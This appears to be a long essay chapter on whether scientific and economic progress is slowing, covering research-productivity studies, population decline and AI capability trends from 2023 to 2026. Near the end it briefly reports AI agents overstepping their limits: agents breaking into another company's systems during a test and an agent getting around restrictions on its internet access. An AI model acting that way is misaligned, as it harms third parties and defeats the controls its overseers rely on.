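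Here Dickerson's objection is stronger. He pointed out that people had been freed from constant want once before, when they took up farming around 9000 BC. He imagined a scholar of hunting who laments that the young pen up animals instead of chasing them, and who cannot foresee writing, metalwork or cities. A few early farmers may well have spent their spare time idly, but the surplus allowed others to become craftsmen. However, Dickerson's example also includes a plateau that lasted about ten thousand years, though it wasn't final. He noted that people domesticated most of their plants and animals early on, and that as late as 1700 most of humanity still lived much as Neolithic farmers had.

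Stent's prediction about the will to do research has not come true so far, because rich countries now employ far more researchers than in 1969. His general idea, that success can undermine its own causes, fits birth rates better, since people have had fewer children as they grew richer.

### Horgan and the end of great discoveries

The science journalist John Horgan took up Stent's argument about discovery, but not his argument about hippies. In *The End of Science* (1996), he argued that nobody would again discover anything as important as evolution, relativity, quantum theory or the structure of DNA. Scientific American's *Was I Wrong about “The End of Science”?* explains that he considers the current scientific picture of reality largely true, so he expects new knowledge mostly to fill in details. He also thinks the remaining mysteries, such as the origin of the universe and of consciousness,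 may be unsolvable.

Many physicists objected. Horgan recalls in *The End of Physics?* that Philip Anderson coined "Horganism" for unwarranted pessimism that might fulfil itself. In 2002 Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of physics by 2020, and won. The bet was a weak test, because the Nobel committee waits for experimental confirmation. Physicists who predicted the Higgs particle in 1964 did not receive their prize until 2013.

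Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist who has severely criticised her own field, still believes there is more to discover, and Scientific American's *Facing the End of Science* quotes her as saying that this is why the field's situation frustrates her. If poor methods have caused the stagnation, better ones could end it. Horgan wrote in *My Doubts about The End of Science* that learning the mathematics of quantum mechanics had made him question his thesis, but in *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science* (2026) he decided that his book hadn't been gloomy enough.

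Even if Horgan is right about fundamental theory, that does little to support the end-state view. He said from the start that people would go on inventing things, and Bostrom's case for a posthuman condition relies on what established physics allows rather than on new laws. Engineering could continue for centuries after physicists had found all the basic laws.

### Measuring how hard ideas are to find

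Stent and Horgan relied on their own judgement of which discoveries were deep. Economists have tried to measure the difficulty of discovery instead. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from the equation

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is therefore the percentage growth that each researcher produces. To get the number of researchers, they divide spending on research by the wage of highly educated workers, which shows how many such people the money could have hired. (One of the group is Charles Jones, whose equation Kremer adapted.)

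Their best-known case is Moore's law. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew steadily, by about 35 per cent a year. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold, so each one contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Depending on which companies' research is counted, the factor ranges from 8 on the narrowest industry-wide measure to 26 on the broadest. The published version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), keeps the figure of 18.

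| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Yearly change in research productivity | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.3 per cent | 13 years |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8 per cent | 10 years |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9 per cent | 7 years |
| Wheat yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | −6.1 per cent | 11 years |
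| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3 per cent | none |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5 per cent | 20 years |

Cotton is the only exception in the table, and that exception disappears if only seed research is counted. Research productivity also fell in most of the individual companies studied. These case studies answer an objection to the economy-wide figure, namely that research might have spread over more and more products without becoming harder in any of them.

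Bloom and colleagues suggest that a form of Jones's equation could explain the decline. If A is the level of technology and S the number of researchers, then

A′/A = αA^(−β)S

where α is a constant and β measures how quickly research gets harder. For the US economy, they estimate β at 3.4, so each 1 per cent rise in TFP makes research about 3.4 per cent less productive.

Suppose a country has 1 million researchers, its TFP is growing by 1.5 per cent a year, and its research productivity halves every 13 years. The table shows how many researchers it would need to keep TFP growing at 1.5 per cent, and how fast TFP would grow if the number of researchers stayed at 1 million.

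| Year | Researchers needed for steady growth | Growth rate with 1 million researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1.5 per cent |
| 13 | 2 million | 0.9 per cent |
| 26 | 4 million | 0.6 per cent |
| 52 | 16 million | 0.4 per cent |
| 104 | 256 million | 0.2 per cent |

After a century of steady 1.5 per cent growth, the country would need more researchers than the United States has workers, though someone who saw only the growth rate would not notice the change. If the number of researchers stayed at 1 million, growth would never quite stop, but TFP would take about 190 years to double and about 49,000 years to rise tenfold.

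### How much depends on the definition

Bloom and colleagues count a constant percentage gain as a constant flow of ideas. They admit that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If each idea instead adds a fixed amount, as Philippon thinks, the same number of equally useful ideas produces a smaller percentage gain every year, and by their definition research productivity falls.

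This explains only part of the decline. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, their measure for the US economy fell by a factor of 8. On Philippon's straight line, TFP rose about 1.7-fold over that time, so the absolute gain per researcher still fell by a factor of four to five. The steady yearly gains he found therefore came from a rapidly growing research effort. Anyone who extends his line for another century implicitly assumes that this effort will keep growing too.

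The estimate of β is also much more pessimistic than Kremer's. In the equation Kremer used, with research proportional to the number of researchers, it corresponds to a φ of −2.4, compared with his 0.4. A likely reason is that Kremer counted everyone alive as a potential inventor, whereas Bloom and colleagues count research spending, which has grown far faster than population. If some of that extra spending went on work that earlier inventors did without pay or without calling it research, the true figure lies between the two.

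### Inventions that can happen only once

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argues that growth has slowed because the great inventions of 1870 to 1970 transformed daily life in ways that nobody can repeat. American homes gained electric light, running water, indoor toilets and the telephone, and cars replaced horses. Once nearly every home has running water, no invention can deliver that gain again. Gordon regards the productivity boom of 1996 to 2004 as a temporary blip, as Bloom and colleagues note, and expects growth to return at best to the slower rates of 1973 to 1996.

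Gordon is right that these gains were one-time events, but others of the same size may remain. An observer in 1870 could also have called the railway and the telegraph one-time gains, and control of ageing would be another. Gordon's evidence supports a forecast of American living standards over a few decades, and he doesn't claim to know how many large inventions are still possible.

Park, Leahey and Funk tried to measure the character of new work directly in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents by what later authors cited. In simplified form, a paper's score is

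(F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. A paper that makes its predecessors obsolete scores close to 1, and one that builds on them scores close to −1. Average scores for papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010. Horgan cites the result as support for his thesis.

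Holst and colleagues objected in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that the database lacked references for many older papers. If a paper has no recorded references, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Suppose the true average is always 0, but 30 per cent of early records and 2 per cent of recent ones lack references. The measured average then falls from 0.3 to 0.02. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remains when they exclude papers without recorded references. Other critics point out that reference lists have grown longer, which lowers the score because later papers have more chances to cite one of a paper's predecessors.

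The dispute isn't settled, but it matters less than the headlines suggested. Park, Leahey and Funk also found that the number of highly disruptive works each year had stayed roughly constant. If so, the average fell because researchers published many more ordinary papers, which fits the finding that each researcher contributes less. The lower average doesn't suggest that major discoveries are ending.

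### More patents, but not more growth

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) present the strongest recent challenge to Bloom's interpretation in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Using confidential census records, they followed US firms from 1977 to 2021 and found that research spending had tripled but sales per worker were growing no faster, the same puzzle Bloom had found. They then asked separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth.

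They used patents to count ideas. Patents per dollar of research fell among listed companies, as earlier studies had found, but rose among all firms. A firm that doubled its research spending obtained about 20 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 40 per cent more in the 2010s. The link between patents and growth didn't weaken either. If a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the period from 1977 and 3.7 points faster in the period from 2012. Since the early 2000s, other influences common to all firms have held growth down.

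Patents are an imperfect measure of new ideas, since firms can patent trivial things and many good ideas are never patented. Fort and colleagues partly address this by looking separately at patents that other firms cite and at breakthroughs, and both also became more frequent per dollar. They acknowledge that ideas outside the patent system might have become harder to find.

Their results conflict with Bloom's less than the title implies. They found that more research brings more patents a year, but not necessarily faster percentage growth in the stock of patents. A firm with 100 patents that adds 10 a year grows its stock by 10 per cent, while a firm with 1,000 must add 100 to grow at the same rate. Research can therefore produce as many ideas per dollar as ever while exponential growth requires more and more spending.

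But if the causes of slow growth are economic rather than scientific, a change of policy could remove them. Fort and colleagues mention two possible causes, the weaker spread of ideas between firms and the power of very large companies. NBER's *Patterns of Inventor Employment and Creative Output* reports that productivity growth has slowed markedly since 2005, although the share of inventors in the labour force has risen by over 70 per cent, and that a country's capacity to innovate depends partly on which firms employ them. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if the causes are economic, extra researchers, human or artificial, might not be enough to speed up growth.

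### Slow progress or a ceiling?

We can't infer from rising research costs alone whether progress will continue slowly without end, level off far above today's level, or level off just above it. Research productivity in computer chips, for example, halves every ten years, faster than in the economy as a whole. Yet Magnus Vinding's essay *The future of growth* cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that the laws of physics would allow a one-kilogram computer with about 10⁴⁰ times the performance of the machines of his day. Engineers may never get close to that limit, but chip research clearly became expensive while physics still allowed vast improvement.

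Chip research gets harder quickly because chips improve so quickly. Bloom and colleagues estimate β for chips at only 0.2. By their equation, a fixed number of researchers could still increase chip density a thousandfold in about 43 years, compared with 20 under Moore's law, if there were no other obstacles. For the economy as a whole, even doubling productivity would take almost two centuries.

American research productivity fell by a factor of nearly 5 between the 1960s and the 1980s, but by only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s. If the economy were close to a limit, the decline should have sped up. Ten-year averages are crude, and some kinds of growth slow down only when they have almost reached their limit. Still, the figures look more like those of an economy that can grow for a long time, with more and more research, than those of one near its limit.

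Slow progress can take many centuries to change the human condition. Bloom and colleagues cite Oeppen and Vaupel's finding that life expectancy for women in the longest-lived country has risen by about 2.4 years per decade since 1840. At that pace, it would take about 1,700 years to rise from the present 87 or so to the 500 years on Bostrom's list. Much of the past gain also came from preventing early deaths, which can't keep adding years at the same rate, so further gains will increasingly depend on slowing ageing.

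### Fewer people to do the research

Population growth is now ending, and moving more people into research can only make up for that temporarily. Bloom and colleagues think slower growth in research effort may already have contributed to the recent slowdown in productivity.

If the number of researchers shrinks by a fixed percentage n each year, their equation gives a ceiling even though good ideas never run out. With an initial growth rate of g, technology can never exceed

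(1 + βg/n)^(1/β)

times its present level. If research never gets harder, so that β is 0, the limit is e^(g/n). The table assumes that TFP grows by 1.5 per cent a year at first.

| Yearly fall in researchers | Highest TFP with β = 3.4 | With β = 1 | With β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 3.2 times today's | 16 times | 3.3 million times |
| 0.5 per cent | 2.0 times | 4 times | 20 times |
| 1 per cent | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 4.5 times |

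If women had about 1.8 children on average and the share of people in research stayed the same, the number of researchers would eventually fall by 0.5 per cent a year. On Bloom's estimate, TFP would then at most roughly double, which would make people about three times as rich as today. Of all the evidence on research, this comes closest to supporting the end-state view.

However, the ceiling holds only if the population never stops shrinking. At 0.5 per cent a year, a population of 10 billion shrinks to about 67 million after a thousand years and to fewer than half a million after two thousand. Charles Jones analysed this case in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) and called the outcome the Empty Planet. Humanity would be slowly dying out, not staying in its present condition. If the population stabilised at any size, technology would again improve without limit, though very slowly.

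Falling population is a more serious problem for anyone who expects rapid transformation. Suppose the population halved while the share of people in research rose tenfold. Research effort would still be five times what it is now, but if research productivity halves every 13 years, that increase could sustain steady growth for only about 30 years. Sustaining it for longer would require researchers whose number doesn't depend on births, and machines are the only obvious candidates.

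## Advances in AI from 2023 to 2026

AI companies now use their own systems to help build the next ones, so there is some direct evidence on whether machines can take over research from people. AI is also more directly relevant to the human condition than population or productivity is. If machines did most of the world's thinking, that would transform the human condition regardless of what happened to economic output.

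### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit, produces the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. It tests AI models on software and reasoning tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time people needed was a good predictor of whether a model would succeed. Models at the time almost always completed tasks that took people less than four minutes, but seldom completed those that took more than four hours.

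As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, a model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR finds this length by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the odds of success on a task that takes a person time t are

(h/t)^b

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the odds are 4 to 1 on a four-hour task, which is an 80 per cent chance, and 1 to 4 on a 64-hour task. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model runs for 16 hours, or that it can do everything a person does in two working days. It applies to the kinds of task that METR can set and mark.

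OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours when METR tested it in March 2026. METR gave only a lower bound for Mythos Preview because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. A rise from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is roughly 270-fold in three years, or a doubling every four and a half months.

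Estimates of the doubling time nevertheless differ by more than a factor of two.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original trend, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 estimates, trend since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 estimates, trend since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 estimates, trend since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
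| Several readings later in 2026 | about 4 months | 8-fold |

The three January estimates use the same measurements, which METR (2026) made with a larger set of tasks, and differ only in where the trend starts. Over two years, horizons would become about 300 times as long at the fastest rate in the table and about 11 times as long at the slowest. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the 89-day doubling time is probably too short.

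*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year but forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been putting more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. When reinforcement learning used only a small share of that power, a company could expand it much faster than it could buy chips. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power.

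METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects all models equally moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. With a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months. One untested possibility is that METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks appear shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong.

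Doublings of the time horizon also represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that AI models have little more trouble with 30-minute tasks than with 2-minute ones. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so a doubling in 2026 probably represents more improvement than a doubling in 2024 did.

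*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities kept improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training is a likely reason for the difference. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

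### A capability index and a saturated test

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch's published figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since 2024 the best score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year, nearly twice as fast as before.

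Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR tested, a gain of about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. At that rate, a gain of fifteen points a year would mean the horizon doubles every four months, which matches recent measurements. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

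The shape of AI progress depends on the scale used to measure it. The same improvement is a straight line on the index and an exponential curve in hours. Neither scale has a unit that represents a fixed amount of intelligence, so nobody can tell from the charts whether AI progress is really linear or exponential.

AI scores on a single test can rise from near zero to near perfect in little more than a year. When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its research-level mathematics problems. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had found many errors in the problems and replaced the original 50 with a corrected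 set of 43.

Test scores level off as they approach 100 per cent, even if a model keeps improving at a steady rate. If the odds of solving a typical problem rise sevenfold every six months, a model that starts at 2 per cent will score about 12, 50, 88 and then 98 per cent, following a logistic curve. This levelling off does not show that the technology has reached its limit, or that it can improve indefinitely. Finding out whether it can improve further requires a harder test.

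### How far AI speeds up AI research

Good's 1965 argument concerned a machine that could design better machines than people can. In 2026, laboratories published figures on an earlier stage, in which AI speeds up the work of researchers who remain in charge. Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these percentages.

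OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents finished research tasks by themselves. Their estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied widely by kind of work, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent of the time at launching them.

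These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the models improve. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the effect on speed. They estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the capability index, the rate of improvement had risen 1.9-fold, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

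METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain of this number. If that is right, without AI Anthropic would have been working about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than about 1.9 times.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the informal polls behind this number as very weak evidence. But the two figures can be partly reconciled. If AI made half the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8 times, as fast. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, similarly argues that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise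 even the total output of code only to a limited extent.

The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement for the most important measurement of the feedback.

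Some people who had long warned about AI reacted with alarm. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as saying "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence naively implied extreme superintelligence within a year, but called for far more and better evidence. Most people with these worries still expected the extreme risks to be a few years away.

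### Evidence that the feedback is still weak

A doubled pace is not necessarily the start of an explosion. In September 2026, Cunningham and others concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. It can do so only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than the amount of research needed for the next improvement grows. This condition resembles the one in Kremer's equation.

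Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes twice as much research as the last. If a doubling makes research 40 per cent faster, the next one takes 2/1.4, or about 1.4 times as long, and progress slows unless the company doing the research adds people or chips. If a doubling makes research 2.5 times as fast, the next takes only 0.8 times as long, and growth is hyperbolic. A company that also keeps buying chips could double its pace in either case, so we can't tell from METR's estimate which case applies.

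Anthropic had been more cautious than METR. Its public August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and in September the company still found no sustained doubling of its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version of the August report was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure considered plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

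Part of the disagreement is about which models to count. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone who looks only at released models could see one jump in 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, about 16 points a year on Epoch's index, fits a steadier pace.

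Naam gives two other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration. One is that the company was partly catching up with its competitors. The other comes from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in the computing power used for training, but that doesn't rule out more staff, data or computing power for experiments, so the economists could still be partly right.

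Naam's main objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He estimates that, at 80 per cent reliability, AI completes research tasks of about 9 minutes in Google's internal data and 16 minutes in OpenAI's, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolations from the capability index give lengths 41 times as great for Google and 33 times as great for OpenAI. Some of the gap arises because METR measures human time using generally skilled programmers. A specialist who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast, but that is not enough to explain the whole gap in either case.

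He adds that the real-world figure has grown much more slowly than forecasts implied. OpenAI's success rates seem inconsistent with this, since they at least doubled between March and October. The formula for the odds of success helps explain how both can be right. The last two rows of this table come from fitting that formula to OpenAI's figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks.

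| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Implied length at 50 per cent success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied length at 80 per cent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The length of task that agents could complete 50 per cent of the time doubled about every five months, but the length they could complete 80 per cent of the time hardly changed. The 80 per cent figure is rough because it is much shorter than the tasks measured. Still, it suggests that the agents became much better at sometimes completing a long task without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Occasional success on long tasks helps a researcher who can check the result and try again, but a company that wants to remove people from the process needs dependable agents.

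### Why some forecasters expect decades

Test scores also don't show how soon AI could do most of the work in the economy. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work. Erdil preferred to extrapolate revenue because no benchmark measures the ability to do people's jobs. He estimated that work people can do from home earns about $20 trillion a year worldwide. Sales at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach that level in 7 or 8 years if they kept growing exponentially, but would take centuries if they stayed on the linear trend they had followed since early 2023.

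Erdil chose a path between these extremes, on which the growth rate falls by about 30 per cent with each doubling. Each doubling then takes about 43 per cent longer than the one before, so if the first takes a year, seven take about 26 years instead of 7. His precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast after the dotcom boom ended.

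The slowdown Erdil forecast had not arrived by 2026. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Total growth can accelerate even if no single company's does. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic came to account for more of the revenue. If Anthropic's growth slows, total growth will slow too. Erdil's forecast covers decades, so a year and a half of fast growth is only modest evidence against it.

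He also doubted that AI could set off an explosion by improving only its own software. Researchers do much more than write code, and new methods need data and large experiments. If the number of artificial researchers grew a thousandfold but the chips available for experiments did not, most of the researchers would have to wait. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that within ten years algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months without much growth in computing power. He admitted that his arguments on this point were not very strong.

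Another of Erdil's arguments concerns the cost of running AI systems. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he estimated that they are only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at more independent research tasks. Evolution had far longer to optimise the brain for perception and movement than for arithmetic, so computers' advantage shrinks as they take on more of what people do well. Erdil expected AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaces. If present trends continue, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about 10^26 operations a second, roughly ten times his estimate for all human brains combined.

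Erdil nevertheless thinks it quite plausible that broad automation will eventually make the economy grow explosively. He disagrees with forecasters who expect faster change much more about what has to happen first and how long it will take than about whether humanity's present condition will last.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden break. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and argue that the speed of each is limited in its own way. Organisations have to rearrange their work before they benefit fully, as they did with electricity and computers. Adoption is slower still in medicine and other fields where errors are dangerous. A widely used American tool for predicting sepsis performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.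 According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the economy over decades while people remain in control of it. Their argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and large companies, and weaker for AI laboratories, which can adopt a new model on the day they finish training it, without anyone's approval.

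Tyler Cowen has estimated that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. He expects the slower parts of the economy, such as government, health care and education, to hold back the rest. An increase of that size would not by itself transform the human condition. If growth rose from 2 to 2.5 per cent, the economy would be 28 per cent larger after fifty years than it would otherwise have been, and 63 per cent larger after a century.

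The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts, along with forecasters who have unusually good records. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence will exist before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance that it will exist by 2050. This implies about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. To qualify, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

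### Short, long and broad timelines

These slow forecasts, such as Erdil's median of 20 years, would have seemed fast not long ago. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that in 2016 a writer needed 8,500 words to argue that advanced AI had more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, people with "short" timelines thought that extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, and those with "long" timelines saw no sign that it would come in the next 30.

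A reader of Toner's post objected that this shift has occurred mainly among people close to the technology industry. When someone asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs, they laughed and said it wouldn't happen in their lifetimes. The physicists may have known too little about AI, or the technologists too little about physics. In either case, the change in forecasts shows that the progress surprised informed people, but not that the new forecasts are right.

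In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should spread their expectations about AI over a wide range of dates rather than choose between short and long timelines. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident that their own camp is right, he says, and many of them are individually uncertain too. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he put only a 27 per cent chance on its happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

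Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years, and he gives about a one in five chance that such AI arrives within the next five years. METR's doubling falls far short of his threshold because it applies to one company's progress on one technology.

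Kokotajlo's changing forecasts support Ord's wide range. His median was 2027 a few years ago, then moved later, and by November 2026 he was expecting an explosion in 2027 again. If new evidence can lead one of the most careful forecasters to shift his estimate back and forth by several years, no one knows enough to justify a narrow range. Someone who accepts Ord's position should prepare for transformation within a few years while continuing projects that need a decade to produce results.

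### From a 16-hour to a 167-hour horizon

Full-time work is about 167 hours a month. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 167-hour one is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. The table's March 2026 date for the 16-hour level is an assumption. So is the yearly gain in the last row, which was chosen to show what linear growth would mean.

| Assumption | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every 4 months | 13.5 months | spring 2027 |
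| Horizon doubles every 7 months | 24 months | spring 2028 |
| Horizon rises by 12 hours a year | 12.6 years | late 2038 |

The two exponential rates give results less than a year apart here, while the linear path takes more than a decade longer. Horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, so the last row requires an abrupt change in the trend. That could happen if companies run short of chips, money or checkable tasks, but the measurements up to late 2026 do not show that it has begun. According to Infobae, METR told Anthropic's readers that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, although it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident in this conclusion.

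A system with a month-long horizon would still fail at half of month-long tasks. With b equal to 1, it would reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about 42 hours and 99 per cent only on tasks of about 1.7 hours. Frequent failure matters little if the work is easy to check, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, but it matters a great deal if a mistake could injure someone or if checking takes as long as doing the work.

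Adoption and physical processes add further delays. An AI system might design a drug against ageing in an afternoon, but a trial would have to follow people for years to find out whether they lived longer. Faster thinking can reduce the number of failed trials without making any one trial much shorter. Physical delays are less of an obstacle to a transformation in which machines do most of the thinking, because software can spread as fast as companies can build data centres.

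People can also decide to slow down. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. According to Reuters, the company then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

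The companies did pause, but only briefly. By early December, Zvi's *AI #197* was describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. If horizons double every four months, a two-month halt by every company reduces growth by half a doubling, and a halt by one company reduces it by less because its competitors keep going. A delay of decades would require an agreement that also bound the companies and governments that opposed this one.
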